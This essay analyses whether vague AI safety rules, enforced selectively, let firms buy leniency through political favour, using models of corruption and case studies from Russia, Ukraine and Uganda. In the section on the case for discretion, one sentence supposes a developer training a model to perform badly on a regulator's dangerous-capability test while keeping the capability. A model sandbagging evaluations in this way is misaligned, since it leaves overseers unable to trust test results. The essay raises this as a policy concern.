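# Vague AI safety rules, selective enforcement and political favour

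## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

AI safety rules are legal duties that governments place on artificial intelligence companies to prevent serious harm, such as cyberattacks or help with making biological weapons. Some duties are precise, such as filing a given report by a given date. Others are vague, such as keeping a system "safe" or taking "reasonable care", and an official or a judge decides later whether the company did so. One objection to vague duties comes from the study of corrupt economies. If no company can be sure that it complies, and officials decide whom to pursue, companies may gain more from pleasing the officials than from making their systems safer.

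The phrase "crony capitalism" spread in the 1980s as a description of the Philippine economy under Ferdinand Marcos, and again after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Holcombe (2013), in *Crony Capitalism*, defines it as an economic system in which the profitability of business depends on political connections. Accounts of such systems often mention laws that would stop nearly all business if read strictly, but that officials enforce only now and then. Firms on good terms with the officials carry on as before. When a firm is troublesome, officials suddenly apply the law to it, and it faces fines or worse.

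The fullest scholarly version concerns Russia. Bækken's doctoral thesis, *Selective Law Enforcement in Russian Politics*, borrows the idea of "suspended punishment" from the political scientist Alena Ledeneva. Ledeneva argues that Russia's written rules are so incoherent, and fit the working economy so badly, that almost everyone breaks some of them. The state has neither the means nor the wish to punish everyone, so anyone can be punished at any time, and unwritten rules determine who is. In a shorter openDemocracy essay, *How Russia really works*, Ledeneva describes those unwritten rules as know-how that people use to steer the enforcement of the formal rules to their own advantage. Another openDemocracy essay, on how law sustains the Russian system, goes further, arguing that Russian agencies have no interest in reducing violations because each one opens "a bargaining space".

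Holcombe, drawing on the economist Fred McChesney, points to firms that would rather avoid politics but support officials in exchange for perhaps nothing more than being left alone. This differs from the usual picture of cronyism, in which a company lobbies for a subsidy or a tariff. The support need not be a bribe. A favour here means anything a firm gives officials that the rule does not require, such as a donation, public praise, silence about a policy it dislikes, or a concession on an unrelated matter. A compliance-for-favour dynamic exists where firms secure lenient treatment through such favours and not by meeting the rule.

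### Four conditions

The claim bundles together several things that can be true or false separately:

1. On a strict reading of the law, most firms are in breach, or cannot show that they are not.
2. Officials choose which of those firms to pursue.
3. The penalty is large compared with the cost of keeping officials happy.
4. Favour changes whom officials choose.

The idea that the law makes everyone guilty is probably the most exaggerated part of the story. Bækken interviewed Russian activists, journalists and politicians who had faced legal action, and many of them said that the law could catch anybody. Yet prosecutors refused some of the cases and judges threw out others. Several interviewees also accused the police of planting evidence or producing false witnesses, which would be unnecessary if everyone were already guilty. After a wave of raids over pirated software in 2007, activist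 groups across the country checked their licences, apparently believing that compliance could protect them. Bækken accepts a weaker claim, that the law exposes an unreasonably high share of people and gives officials enough of a pretext to open a case. This is the more sensible claim to test among AI companies.

Officials nearly everywhere, on the other hand, choose which violations to punish, because no modern state can punish them all. A state can do this respectably by publishing its priorities and pursuing the gravest violations first. Officials' prejudices can also skew the choice, even when nobody seeks or gains anything from it.

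The penalty need not come from a court. Bækken found that the proceedings are themselves a punishment, because police hold computers for months and a criminal investigation can bring a travel ban. A company selling access to an AI model could lose heavily from a few weeks off the market, whatever a judge later decided. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, also stresses a standard result about deterrence, that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. Under selective enforcement, the average violator runs a small risk, but a firm that has quarrelled with the government may be almost certain to be punished, so even a moderate penalty would matter a good deal to it.

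The argument depends mostly on the claim that political favour affects whom officials choose to enforce the rules against. Plenty of drivers speed, the police stop only some of them, and the fine hurts, but nobody calls this cronyism unless a friend in the police gets a driver's ticket cancelled.

### Vagueness, discretion and bias

Lawyers distinguish a rule, which fixes in advance what the law requires (a speed limit), from a standard, which leaves it for someone to judge afterwards ("drive reasonably"). *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones that exist. Under a standard, such systems "should be safe and secure", while a rule would require developers to test them for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol. Rules give developers more certainty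 and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Most real duties fall between the two. A safe harbour moves a standard towards a rule by listing steps that protect a firm from penalty if it takes them.

Vagueness is a property of a rule's text, enforcement discretion is the freedom officials have in applying the rule, and political bias is one way of using that freedom. Each can occur without the others. Russian copyright law was clear enough, but the authorities mostly ignored small users of pirated software until they wanted to raid someone. Bækken calls laws of this kind "sleeping statutes". A law can also be vague without giving officials discretion, as when an injured customer sues a developer in an independent court for lack of "reasonable care". The court decides the case, so a minister cannot offer the developer leniency. And an official with a fabricated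 witness can target an opponent even when the law is clear and leaves little discretion.

In Bækken's analysis, vagueness moves power from the text of a rule to the people who apply it. The result can be sensible adaptation to individual cases or persecution, depending on who those people are and who can put pressure on them.

Holcombe makes a comparison that supports the same conclusion, though it fits awkwardly with his thesis that big government causes cronyism. He observes that the Scandinavian states spend heavily yet show less cronyism than many African and Latin American states that spend less, and he attributes this to tighter limits on Scandinavian officials' discretion. The comparison is only suggestive, because he gives no measure of cronyism for either group and the countries differ in many other ways. But if it holds, the amount of regulation is a poor guide to the danger. A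 Just Security article on Canada's AI strategy takes the same view of AI policy, treating whether a state's power over AI is bound by rules and open to review as a better guide than how much the state formally regulates.

Licensing should be treated separately, because an official who controls permission to develop, release or export something can hold a firm back through delay, without finding a breach. The argument then doesn't need the shakiest part of the claim, that every firm is breaking some rule, because every applicant has to wait for approval. Holcombe cites the economist Anne Krueger's work on India in the 1970s, where import restrictions made licences valuable and the licences often went to people with connections.

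The compliance-for-favour dynamic is also easy to confuse with regulatory capture, in which the industry steers its regulator, because both can involve political donations and gentle enforcement. In George Stigler's 1971 theory, which Holcombe summarises, a regulated industry is small, organised and well informed, the public is none of these things, and the agency gradually comes to serve the industry. Firms have the upper hand in capture, whereas officials have it in a compliance-for-favour dynamic. The two should also look different in the record, because capture tends to soften the rules for the whole industry, while trading in favours produces different treatment for firms in the same position.

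### How oversight reaches AI developers

Only a few companies build frontier models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A government can act on a model by asking for tests before release, limiting who may use it or demanding its withdrawal. It can also act on the chips needed to train and run the model.

Chips are a convenient point of control for reasons that Curl and Rozenshtein set out. One user can keep another from using a chip, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Computing power is easy to measure. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity, and some of these centres are visible from satellites. Very few companies dominate the supply chain: Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML supplies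 all the extreme ultraviolet machines that the leading factories use. But restricting chips is also imprecise, because it holds back medical research as much as weapons work.

Curl and Rozenshtein treat concentration as helpful to enforcement, because a regulator has fewer firms to watch. It may also make favour-seeking easier, because each company knows which officials decide its case and those officials know what the company has recently said about them.

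The two handles fit the four conditions differently. An inspector can easily check whether a chip shipment crossed a border or a developer submitted a model for review. It is much harder to establish whether a company's internal safety practices match its public commitments, so a vague duty about internal practice is more likely to leave many firms in possible breach. Export controls on chips work through licences, so they can be used selectively even when no firm is in breach.

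### Whether anyone intended the vagueness

Some scholars of the former Soviet states believe that lawmakers there write bad laws on purpose. Ledeneva suggests that the Russian government could have set clear tax rules to recover the profits the oligarchs made in the 1990s, but that clear rules would have freed the oligarchs from the state's informal control. Bækken adds that crackdowns often came soon after controversial amendments, but assesses only incentives and results and makes no finding about intent. People who give improper instructions seldom write them down. "They don't sign anything", as one Russian journalist put it. Even in the case of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the imprisoned oil magnate, the European Court of Human Rights found grounds to suspect a political motive but no incontestable proof. A defendant may also be guilty and still have been singled out for political reasons.

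There are innocent explanations for vague AI laws. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators begin with broad principles because nobody yet understands the risks well, safety practices are immature and regulators lack expertise. They want close oversight from the start and more rules as knowledge improves. Legislators also compromise on vague wording when they cannot agree on a number. Both approaches are reasonable, and I see no sign of bad faith in either.

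Their recommendation rests on seven stated assumptions, including that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. None concerns whether the regulator will treat firms alike, although the favour problem depends on that.

The incentive does not depend on what the drafters intended. A company responds to what an official can do to it now, and a later government can use a clause that an earlier one wrote in good faith. Holcombe makes a similar point with the American sugar programme, which began as protection for American owners of Cuban sugar farms and later benefited domestic sugar and corn growers who had no part in creating it.

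Officials sometimes speak openly about why they use a power, which is a separate question from why it was drafted. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports an interview with Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Michael said they were. His example concerned safety. By his account, Anthropic refused to pull back a model whose safeguards users could bypass, and came under export controls within two hours. The remark shows a willingness to use trade law to pressure AI companies, but it doesn't show whether a company could avoid that pressure by being agreeable.

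### What would support the claim for AI, and what would count against it

The strongest evidence would be that officials treated two developers with similar models and safety records differently, and that the difference followed donations, praise or a public quarrel. A restriction that officials lifted after a favour, with no change to the model, would be nearly as strong. Company documents showing that a developer weighed a donation against a legal risk would also help.

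Evidence against the claim would include decisions that follow published technical criteria whoever the applicant is, and generous donors getting no easier treatment than their rivals. The claim would also be weaker if companies responded to vague duties mainly with more testing and more lawyers, or if those that sued the government fared no worse afterwards.

The cases cited in two recent arguments fall well short of this standard. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the voluntary testing of models under Executive Order 14409 a "licensing system in disguise" that invites retaliation and cronyism. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Fable, which export controls took off the market for weeks until private talks with the White House ended them. This is good evidence that the government had discretion and that the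 penalty was heavy. But the model came back with new guardrails, which explain its return at least as well as political favour would.

Aaronson's (2026) opinion piece, *The case of Nvidia and the growing risk of AI and corruption*, comes closer. She argues that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used flattery and donations to influence export policy, and that in December 2025 President Trump let the company sell its H200 chip to China in return for a cut of the sales. The case includes both favour and leniency but lacks a comparison. The government's share of the revenue gave it a separate reason to agree, and Nvidia's competitor AMD also received an exemption. If AMD had courted the administration far less, its exemption would weaken Aaronson's reading. Her reading would be much stronger if AMD had courted the administration about as much as Nvidia did and a rival that made less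 effort had been refused.

A lack of penalties is harder to interpret, because officials rarely have to carry out a threat that works. A short list of penalties is consistent with either a fair regulator or a thoroughly cowed industry. A better test is whether companies behave differently when their exposure changes, for instance whether donations and compliments rise after a vague duty takes effect and fall once a safe harbour covers it. Companies' own complaints of persecution also need checking. The director of SOVA, a Russian group that monitors the use of anti-extremism law, told Bækken that claiming political persecution had become a useful strategy even for people with little to complain about. Because there are so few frontier developers and one dominant chip designer, statistics on AI firms alone will not settle much, so the numerical evidence has to come mostly from other industries.

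## When a firm gains more from favour than from compliance

The four conditions fit together in a small model, which is only an illustration. On a strict reading of a vague rule, a firm is in breach with probability v. Officials punish a breach with probability p, and the firm then loses S, which covers fines, legal costs and lost sales. The firm can also spend an amount f on favour. If favour works, p falls as f rises, so p is a function of f. The firm picks the f that makes its total expected cost as small as possible:

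v × p(f) × S + f

Suppose that p(f) = p0 × exp(−f/k). Here p0 is the risk of punishment for a firm in breach that does nothing to please anyone, and k measures how expensive leniency is: every further k of spending cuts the risk by about 63 percent. The firm keeps spending until the last dollar of favour saves exactly one dollar of expected penalty, which happens at

f* = k × ln(v × p0 × S / k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If v × p0 × S is no more than k, even the first dollar fails to earn a profit, and the firm spends nothing.

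As an invented example, let v be 0.9, p0 be 0.2, S be $500 million and k be $10 million. A firm that spends nothing on favour faces an expected penalty of $90 million. The firm does best by spending about $22 million on favour, which cuts the risk of punishment for a breach from 20 percent to about 2 percent. Its expected penalty falls to $10 million, and its total cost, including the spending on favour, is $32 million.

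| Case (p0 = 0.2 throughout) | v | S | k | Expected penalty without favour | Best spending on favour | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, heavy penalty | 0.9 | 500 | 10 | 90 | 22 | 32 |
| Safe harbour | 0.1 | 500 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Graduated penalties | 0.9 | 50 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Officials who ignore favour | 0.9 | 500 | no effect | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Well-connected firm, vague rule | 0.9 | 500 | 1 | 90 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

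Either a safe harbour that cuts v to 0.1 or graduated penalties that cut S to 50 for an ordinary breach would reduce spending on favour to zero. Both reforms only just achieve this, and a firm with unusually good connections (k of 1) would still spend about 2 under either. If f has no effect on p, favour is worthless however vague the rule. The law may still be bad, because it leaves the firm with a large legal risk.

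The example so far holds v fixed, which biases it against vague rules, since a careful company is usually less likely to be in breach than a careless one. So let the firm also spend an amount c on safety and on documenting it, and let v fall to 0.9 × exp(−c/m). Safety and favour now both reduce the firm's expected penalty, and it puts its whole budget into whichever does so more cheaply. With k at 10 and m at 20, it spends 22 on favour and nothing on safety. With m at 5, it spends about 14 on safety and nothing on favour. This all-or-nothing result comes from the formula, which was chosen for convenience, and real firms would spend some on each. But the comparison between k and m seems right. Vagueness raises m, because a safety test gives less legal protection when nobody can say what counts as passing.

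Favour also weakens the firm's incentive to be careful. Reducing v from 0.9 to 0.8 saves the firm 10 in expected penalties if it has spent nothing on officials, but only about 1 if it has spent 22 on them.

### Vague standards when favour plays no part

Most economic writing on vague law ignores political favour and judges vague law less harshly. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between rules and standards as one of timing. Under a rule, the lawmaker decides once, in advance, what the law requires, whereas under a standard each firm's lawyers, and then each court, must work it out again. Writing a rule is therefore worth the effort when the same conduct recurs thousands of times, as with driving. Frontier AI has few developers and changes quickly, so on this reasoning alone a standard looks better.

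Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. Both rules and standards can be crude or elaborate, so a law can limit officials' discretion without being long. A one-line rule requiring developers to report every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power leaves officials little to interpret, but it ignores nearly everything else about the model.

Vagueness can even make firms more careful than the law intends. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when this happens. In their model a firm chooses how risky its conduct is, which they call x. Riskier conduct brings the firm more profit but causes an expected harm L(x) to others. The firm does not know where the court will draw the line, so it faces a probability F(x) of liability that rises with x, and if liable it pays for the whole harm.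 At x*, the level of risk that is best for society, the firm's incentive depends on the sign of

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

where the dashes mark rates of change. If the result is positive, the firm takes more risk than it should. If it is negative, the firm overcomplies. The term on the left reflects the chance of escaping liability, which makes harm cheaper for the firm. The term on the right reflects the fact that a little more care also improves the firm's chance of escaping the whole bill.

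An example with invented figures shows how uncertain liability can lead a firm to take a precaution or skip it. Suppose a firm has a 50 percent chance of being liable for $10 million of harm, so its expected liability is $5 million. One more precaution would cost $1 million, prevent $1 million of harm and cut the chance of liability to 40 percent. Expected liability would fall to 40 percent of $9 million, or $3.6 million. The firm takes the precaution because the $1.4 million reduction exceeds the $1 million cost, though society only breaks even. If the harm at stake is $2 million, the same precaution reduces expected liability by only $0.6 million, so the firm skips it.

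Calfee and Craswell show that overcompliance can occur even when courts err equally often in both directions, especially among firms that dislike risk. It disappears if the penalty starts from zero for a slight breach and grows with the size of the breach. A firm near the line then has little to lose, and only the temptation to undercomply remains. The graduated penalties that ended the spending on favour in the worked example therefore also remove an incentive to be cautious. That incentive may not be worth much for AI, because Calfee and Craswell find undercompliance most likely where the best level of care means reducing the risk of an accident almost to zero, as duties to prevent AI catastrophes seem to require.

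In Calfee and Craswell's model, only a firm's conduct affects its probability of punishment, so a firm worried about punishment spends money on care. In the model of favour, an official's goodwill affects that probability too, so the firm can also spend money on winning that goodwill.

Firms do not seem to like vague rules even when enforcement is honest. In a 2017 summary of their work for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the legal scholars Baker and Raskolnikov say that more uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is "targeted", meaning that larger departures from the law are more likely to draw a case. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* explains why. Greater uncertainty makes a regulator more likely to judge a firm's effort far too low and also more likely to judge it far better than necessary, but the firm suffers from the first judgment and gains nothing from the second. Baker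 and Raskolnikov think this is why large, well-advised corporations lobby for clarification and will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear.

### Why an official might want a vaguer rule

An official who values favour has the opposite interest. In the worked example, raising v from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the firm's spending on favour from nothing to 22. Each doubling of v adds about 7, so the increase slows as v rises. When v is 0.5, which leaves half of all firms exposed, the firm already spends 16, nearly three quarters of the amount at 0.9. The official therefore doesn't need a law that everyone breaks, which fits Bækken's doubts about that part of the Russian story. Doubling the penalty, S, also adds about 7.

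A firm can win a politician's favour by employing people it does not need. *Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) models a politician who wants these jobs because the workers or their unions will support the politician. The politician can offer the firm subsidies, though these hurt the politician politically, and either side may bribe the other. If their deals were binding, they would agree on the same number of unneeded jobs whoever controlled the firm's hiring, and control would affect only who paid whom. But courts do not enforce corrupt deals, so a politician who has taken a bribe to relax a regulation can demand another for the same thing.

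When Shleifer and Vishny rule out bribes, control over a firm matters a great deal, and private firms that remain under political control can fare worst. If the state owns a firm with $50 million of profit, the politician must find a subsidy to pay for $50 million of unneeded wages. If private shareholders own the firm but the politician still controls hiring through regulation, the politician can make the shareholders pay. Politicians in this model never want to give up control over firms, although Shleifer and Vishny add that those who answer to taxpayers may have reason to. AI developers are private, and some are valuable enough for an official to want a lot from them, such as a data centre in a particular district. The model shows why such an official might be reluctant to clarify a rule, but it doesn't show that any official has acted this way.

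Leniency is also inexpensive to give. Hollyer and Wantchekon, in *Corruption and Ideology in Autocracies* (2014), study rulers who let loyal bureaucrats take bribes and prosecute disloyal ones. They compare this to an efficiency wage, an unusually high salary that makes an employee afraid of losing the job. The ruler doesn't need to raise money for it and "need only turn a blind eye". Leniency is also hard for the public to see and easy to adjust for each person. All of this also applies to leniency towards companies.

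But a self-interested official can set v too high. Suppose the firm in the example stands to earn only 30 from staying in the market. At a v of 0.9 its total cost is 32, so it leaves and the official collects nothing. The official does best by setting v at about 0.74, where the firm spends 20 on favour and just stays. Razo (2015), in *Political Economy of Crony Capitalism*, describes the same difficulty in dictatorships. Discretion allows a ruler to hand out privileges and punishments one recipient at a time, but it also makes every promise of protection doubtful, which keeps investors away. Razo argues that social ties around the ruler can make such private promises believable. Hollyer and Wantchekon describe a different problem, that selective leniency attracts opportunists with no real loyalty. They use it to explain why some autocrats create independent anti-corruption agencies that restrict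 the autocrats' own freedom to reward people.

Under licensing, officials don't need a breach to act against a firm, so v becomes 1 in the worked example and spending on favour rises to about 23. Economists often model an official who controls permission as a monopolist selling it. Shleifer and Vishny (1993) argue in *Corruption* that corruption is especially high under weak governments that do not control their own agencies. Several agencies may then each demand something for their consent, regardless of how much the others have taken. If two agencies could each impose the full penalty in the example, the firm would spend about 44 on favour instead of 22.

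Shleifer and Vishny also argue that bribery does more economic damage than taxation because it has to be secret. Their argument applies less well to the favours AI companies might offer, because a company can praise a minister on television or announce a lawful donation, and the publicity may be part of what the minister wants.

### Paying for leniency or changing the rule

A firm that dislikes a rule can also try to get it changed. *Bribes, Lobbying, and Development* (Harstad and Svensson, 2011) compares three responses to a regulation: complying, bribing the official to bend it, and lobbying the government to relax it. According to the abstract of an earlier version, the main difference between lobbying and bribing is that a change in the rule lasts longer, while an official who takes a bribe can hardly promise not to ask for another.

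Firms prefer bribery at a low level of development and switch to lobbying at a high enough level. They must invest to reach that level, but once a firm has built a factory, an official can demand a larger bribe. Where this "holdup" problem is severe, firms never invest enough to make lobbying worthwhile, and the country can stay trapped in poverty and corruption.

This account suggests that large AI developers will lobby, since they have already invested heavily and are mostly based in rich countries. The worked example also supports lobbying. A safe harbour would cut the firm's total annual cost from 32 to 10, saving the 22 it spends on favour each year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that saving is worth a single payment of up to 220. In this position, Holcombe's firms that donate to be left alone would do better to spend the money on lobbying for a clearer statute.

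Firms may not campaign for a clearer statute, for two reasons. A clearer statute protects every firm, so each is tempted to let its rivals pay for the campaign. The best-connected firm also gains little from clarity. In the example, a firm with a k of 1 has a total cost of 5.5 under the vague rule, against 32 for a rival with a k of 10. A safe harbour saves the connected firm only about 2 and shrinks its advantage from 26.5 to less than 7. It may reasonably prefer the vague rule, even though the rule costs it money. Baker and Raskolnikov observe that large corporations want clear rules, but they had in mind firms that face uncertain law, not firms with private access to the regulator.

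Harstad and Svensson's distinction is also less clear when a government can exempt one company. The company has then changed the rule, but only for itself, and a later official can revoke the exemption. Olofsgård and Desai argue in *The Costs of Political Influence* that influential firms must also give up some control over their own decisions in exchange for such protection.

### The case for discretion

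The strongest reason to give officials discretion is that they can use information a fixed rule leaves out. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Two models just above the threshold get the same treatment, even if tests show that one can break into hospital networks and the other cannot write a working program. An official with discretion could use those test results to treat the two models differently.

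*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) argues that a vague standard can use information that even the official lacks. Care costs some firms more than others, but courts cannot observe those costs, so they set one standard of reasonable care, suited to the average firm. If everyone knows exactly where that standard lies, a firm slightly below it pays for all the harm it causes, while a firm that meets it pays nothing. Firms with very different costs therefore cluster at the standard. Those that could cheaply do more have no reason to, and many that find care expensive do too much.

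Uncertainty about the line removes this cliff. A firm that finds care cheap takes more of it, to be safer from liability, and a firm that finds it expensive takes less. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* calls this the "smoothing channel". It also describes a "projection channel", in which a firm that knows only its own costs uses them to judge what is normal. If care is cheap for the firm, it supposes that care is fairly cheap for others and that a court will expect a lot. Its belief about the legal standard then moves towards the level of care that would be ideal for it. The published version, which has the same title, reports that uncertainty improves incentives for firms with unusually high or low costs and worsens them for those in the middle.

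The smoothing argument assumes that legal errors are random, which they are not in a crony system. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci model the uncertainty as "legal noise", random errors unrelated to the characteristics of the particular case. If courts make such errors, a firm can improve its odds only by taking more care. If the errors benefit firms that officials like, a firm that finds care expensive may also find favour cheap, and the useful sorting of firms by cost disappears.

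Firms can also abuse precise rules. Kaplow (1997) notes in *General Characteristics of Rules* that parties devise complicated schemes to get round simple commands. A developer facing a threshold for computing power might stop a training run just below it. A developer that knows which dangerous-capability test a regulator uses could train its model to do badly on that test while keeping the capability. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci cite work by Ederer and colleagues showing that uncertainty about how a scheme weighs different measures of performance can reduce such gaming. They also cite Lang's model of enforcement, in which uncertainty about how an authority will judge firms can improve the selection of firms that go ahead with a doubtful action.

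Discretion can benefit the firms themselves. Baker and Raskolnikov find that more uncertainty can leave a firm seeking advance approval better off, provided the regulator is more likely to approve a proposal that greatly exceeds the legal standard. Exceeding the standard, which earns the firm nothing under ordinary enforcement, then improves its chance of approval. There is therefore a respectable theoretical case for licensing, but it is also the power that officials can most easily sell.

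These are good arguments, but most of them support discretion over evidence and tests much more than discretion over whom to pursue. A regulator can keep its test questions secret and still say in advance which models must take the test and what result counts as a failure. An expert who weighs unexpected evidence about a model can write down their reasons. It is much harder to justify letting an official choose, without explanation, which of two similar developers to investigate, and favour gets most of its value from that freedom.

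### How much favour buys

None of these models can show how strongly p responds to f in a given country. The whole dispute depends on that number, and the worked example's value, k = 10, was an assumption.

How much a firm spends on favour is a poor guide to how well favour works. With the other figures unchanged, a firm spends about 22 whether k is 10 or 64, but the money removes almost nine tenths of its risk when k is 10 and less than a third when k is 64. Spending is greatest when k is about 33. It falls towards zero both when favour hardly works and when it works so well that a small gesture is enough. A country where companies give officials very little might therefore have honest enforcement, or officials who are very cheap to please.

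Favours that involve no payment are even harder to interpret. A company that keeps quiet about a bad policy has no expense to record, yet the official may value its silence more than a donation. The formula also assumes that the firm starts out neutral, with risk p0. A company that has publicly attacked the government may face a higher risk, in which case it benefits from silence even if donations and compliments achieve nothing.

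The response probably varies within a country too, because a tax inspector, a judge and a trade minister face different pressures. An election, for example, can replace the minister but leave the other two in their jobs.

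## Case studies of states that rule by selective enforcement

Scholars have studied selective enforcement in several countries through interviews, leaked recordings and single cases followed for years. Their work cannot measure how much favour lowers a firm's risk, but it shows how officials make threats believable and how people learn what will keep them safe. Scholars disagree about what officials need to make threats believable. Some stress secret evidence, others burdensome laws, and others unpredictability.

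### Russia

Ledeneva (2001), in *Unwritten rules*, shows how Russian businesses were affected by suspended punishment, the constant threat of punishment for people who cannot obey every rule. Before Russia reformed its taxes, the nominal rates often added up to more than 100 percent of a firm's revenue, so firms had to evade some taxes to do well. Officials could respond to a breach of an unwritten rule by enforcing a written one, which gave firms more reason to respect the unwritten rules.

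When the government faced an unexpected expense, high-ranking officials phoned bankers and industrialists and asked for large donations. Donors who asked why could come under pressure to hand shares to a competitor or to the state. To punish someone, officials could first use the fire brigade, the tax police and the sanitation department, which all had codes to enforce, and then turn to bad publicity and criminal charges. Private interests used the law in the same way, especially in insolvency cases.

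Ledeneva compares two businessmen as evidence that enforcement was selective. The media magnate Vladimir Gusinskii became the first target of a campaign against oligarchs in the summer of 2000, while Roman Abramovich completed a merger that gave his group control of three quarters of Russia's aluminium production. However, the pamphlet does not establish that the authorities had equally good cases against both men.

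Bækken experienced this problem of proof himself. In 2011, while he was doing fieldwork on selective enforcement, two men collected him from his hotel, and migration officials cancelled his visa. They told him that his university internship did not permit independent research. They also knew that he had met regional Communist Party leaders the day before, and they asked about his interest in the coming elections. Two Norwegian colleagues, both doctoral students in law, disagreed about the cause. One said that he should have had the right visa, while the other said that nobody in Russia followed the visa rules, so the interviews must have been the reason. Both may have been right, and no document could have shown whether the interviews prompted the cancellation.

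The system also came to depend less on telephone calls. Bækken describes how influence over the legal system became more centralised during Vladimir Putin's first two terms as president, and how officials and their potential targets came to know the political guidelines without instructions. A prosecution had also come to signal that the target was in trouble with the authorities, so other people might avoid the target whether or not they believed the charge. A prosecuted company could lose customers and lenders long before a trial.

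The openDemocracy essay on how law sustains the Russian system argues that everyone believes everyone else is breaking the rules, so people who try to obey them, or ask for better ones, seem like marginal figures. This is another reason to doubt that firms in such a system would campaign for clearer law.

### Ukraine and the use of files

There is unusually direct evidence about Leonid Kuchma, president of Ukraine from 1994 to 2005, because a bodyguard secretly recorded conversations in his office. Before an election in 1999, Kuchma wanted the directors of the country's collective farms to deliver votes, so he told the head of the security service to have a tax official visit each director and explain how much material the state held on him. He told the interior minister that directors who failed to deliver the required number of votes should end up "where you should be". Choy (2020), in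 *Kompromat*, takes these orders from a 2001 article by the political scientist Keith Darden, who called the system a "blackmail state".

Darden identified three elements: leaders tolerate and even encourage corruption; the tax ministry, the interior ministry and the secret police record who has done what; and officials use these records against anyone who disobeys. As long as people comply, the state mostly just watches, though it sometimes takes a share of the proceeds. It can also demand more than votes and money. An openDemocracy article on a later Ukrainian case describes pressure on businessmen to testify against the government's opponents.

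Darden's later article, *The Integrity of Corrupt States* (2008), combines the Ukrainian material with an analysis of 132 countries. He found that graft can strengthen the state where leaders track it and grant it as an informal payment for obedience. Such a state may collect taxes and repress its opponents effectively. Prosecutions under Kuchma seem to have been rare, as one would expect if the threat of prosecution worked. The method was older than Kuchma's presidency. Darden mentions that the KGB archives in Lithuania were full of reports of illegal activity that the Soviet authorities had never acted on.

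Riabchuk (2018) argues in *Peculiar strength of a «weak state»* that the blackmail state filled a gap left by the Communist Party, because Soviet institutions could not function without the party's direction. It worked tolerably well for taxation and repression, but it only postponed the reforms that Ukraine needed.

Choy argues that a ruler who already controls the police still has reason to use blackmail, because governments need public support to punish people harshly, and the public gives that support more readily when it believes the target is guilty. Britain, for example, turned Irish opinion against itself by executing the rebel leaders after the Easter Rising of 1916. A ruler with evidence of a real crime runs less risk of such a backlash.

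In Choy's model, the state can impose a limited penalty on anyone. If it publishes evidence of a crime, it can add a further penalty π, where

π = r × β

Here r is the strength of the public's wish to see wrongdoers punished, and β is the state's ability to broadcast the evidence. The state can instead demand a payment b, of up to π, for keeping the evidence secret. But it must leave crime profitable. If the state taxes offenders and everyone else at the same rate, a person who gains k from an offence, and whom the police detect with probability p, will commit it only if

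p × b ≤ k

Suppose an offence earns the offender $100,000 and the police detect half of all offenders. The state can then demand up to $200,000 from each one it catches, provided the offender can pay and the threatened penalty is large enough. If it regularly demands more, people stop offending and the state loses the income.

The model accounts for police who investigate crimes and then do nothing. Choy quotes a Russian general describing his regional anticrime unit in the 1990s, from an interview Ledeneva did for her later book. The unit had the names and addresses it needed to attack the gangs, but the gangs had protection from above, so it could only collect compromising material and wait. Choy uses this case to distinguish blackmail from capture of the state by criminals, because criminals who controlled the state would not want it to spend money investigating them.

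Choy predicts blackmail where a state is bad at collecting taxes, while Darden finds that blackmail states can collect them well. Both can be right if blackmail is how a state with weak tax offices gets people to pay. A rich country with efficient tax offices would need the money less, but its politicians might still want support, and Choy notes that blackmail can be used to get that too.

Choy's argument implies that the kind of breach matters for AI companies. A late report would hardly outrage the public, but proof that a developer had hidden a dangerous flaw might. Bækken's research on Russia suggests that officials can manage without files, because unclear or overly burdensome laws expose people to prosecution even when nobody has been watching them. An AI regulator could have both unclear laws and files, because developers send it test results and incident reports, from which it may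 build up a file on every company without any surveillance.

### Uganda and deliberate confusion

In June 2014 a police officer in northern Uganda shot dead a member of a village vigilante group. The authorities, unable to protect the village from crime, had asked it to form the group a year earlier. A resident had falsely reported that the vigilantes were armed and robbing people. When the dead man's brother went to the police, they told him to settle the matter "at home", which people there understood as an invitation to attack the resident's family. Instead, he collected witness statements and took them to police headquarters in Gulu and then Kampala. For years the police neither refused his complaint nor resolved it.

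Tapscott (2021) uses the case in *Arbitrary States* to explain what she calls institutionalised arbitrariness. Ugandans know that the state can use overwhelming violence without being held accountable, but they cannot predict when officials will intervene or which matters they will claim authority over. The brother kept waiting partly because the procedure might have worked. Though the agencies are fragmented, people experience them as one power. Because citizens can neither ignore the state nor rely on it, they police themselves, and no local group becomes strong enough to challenge the government.

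Tapscott conducted 303 interviews, mostly around Gulu, where residents oppose the government and remember a long civil war. Either fact might have affected their view of the state, so she did another 76 interviews in three towns with different histories. People in all three experienced the state as arbitrary, even in Mbarara, where residents support the government and saw less conflict. This makes local resentment an unlikely explanation. But all four places have the same government, so the comparison cannot show how people would behave under a more predictable one.

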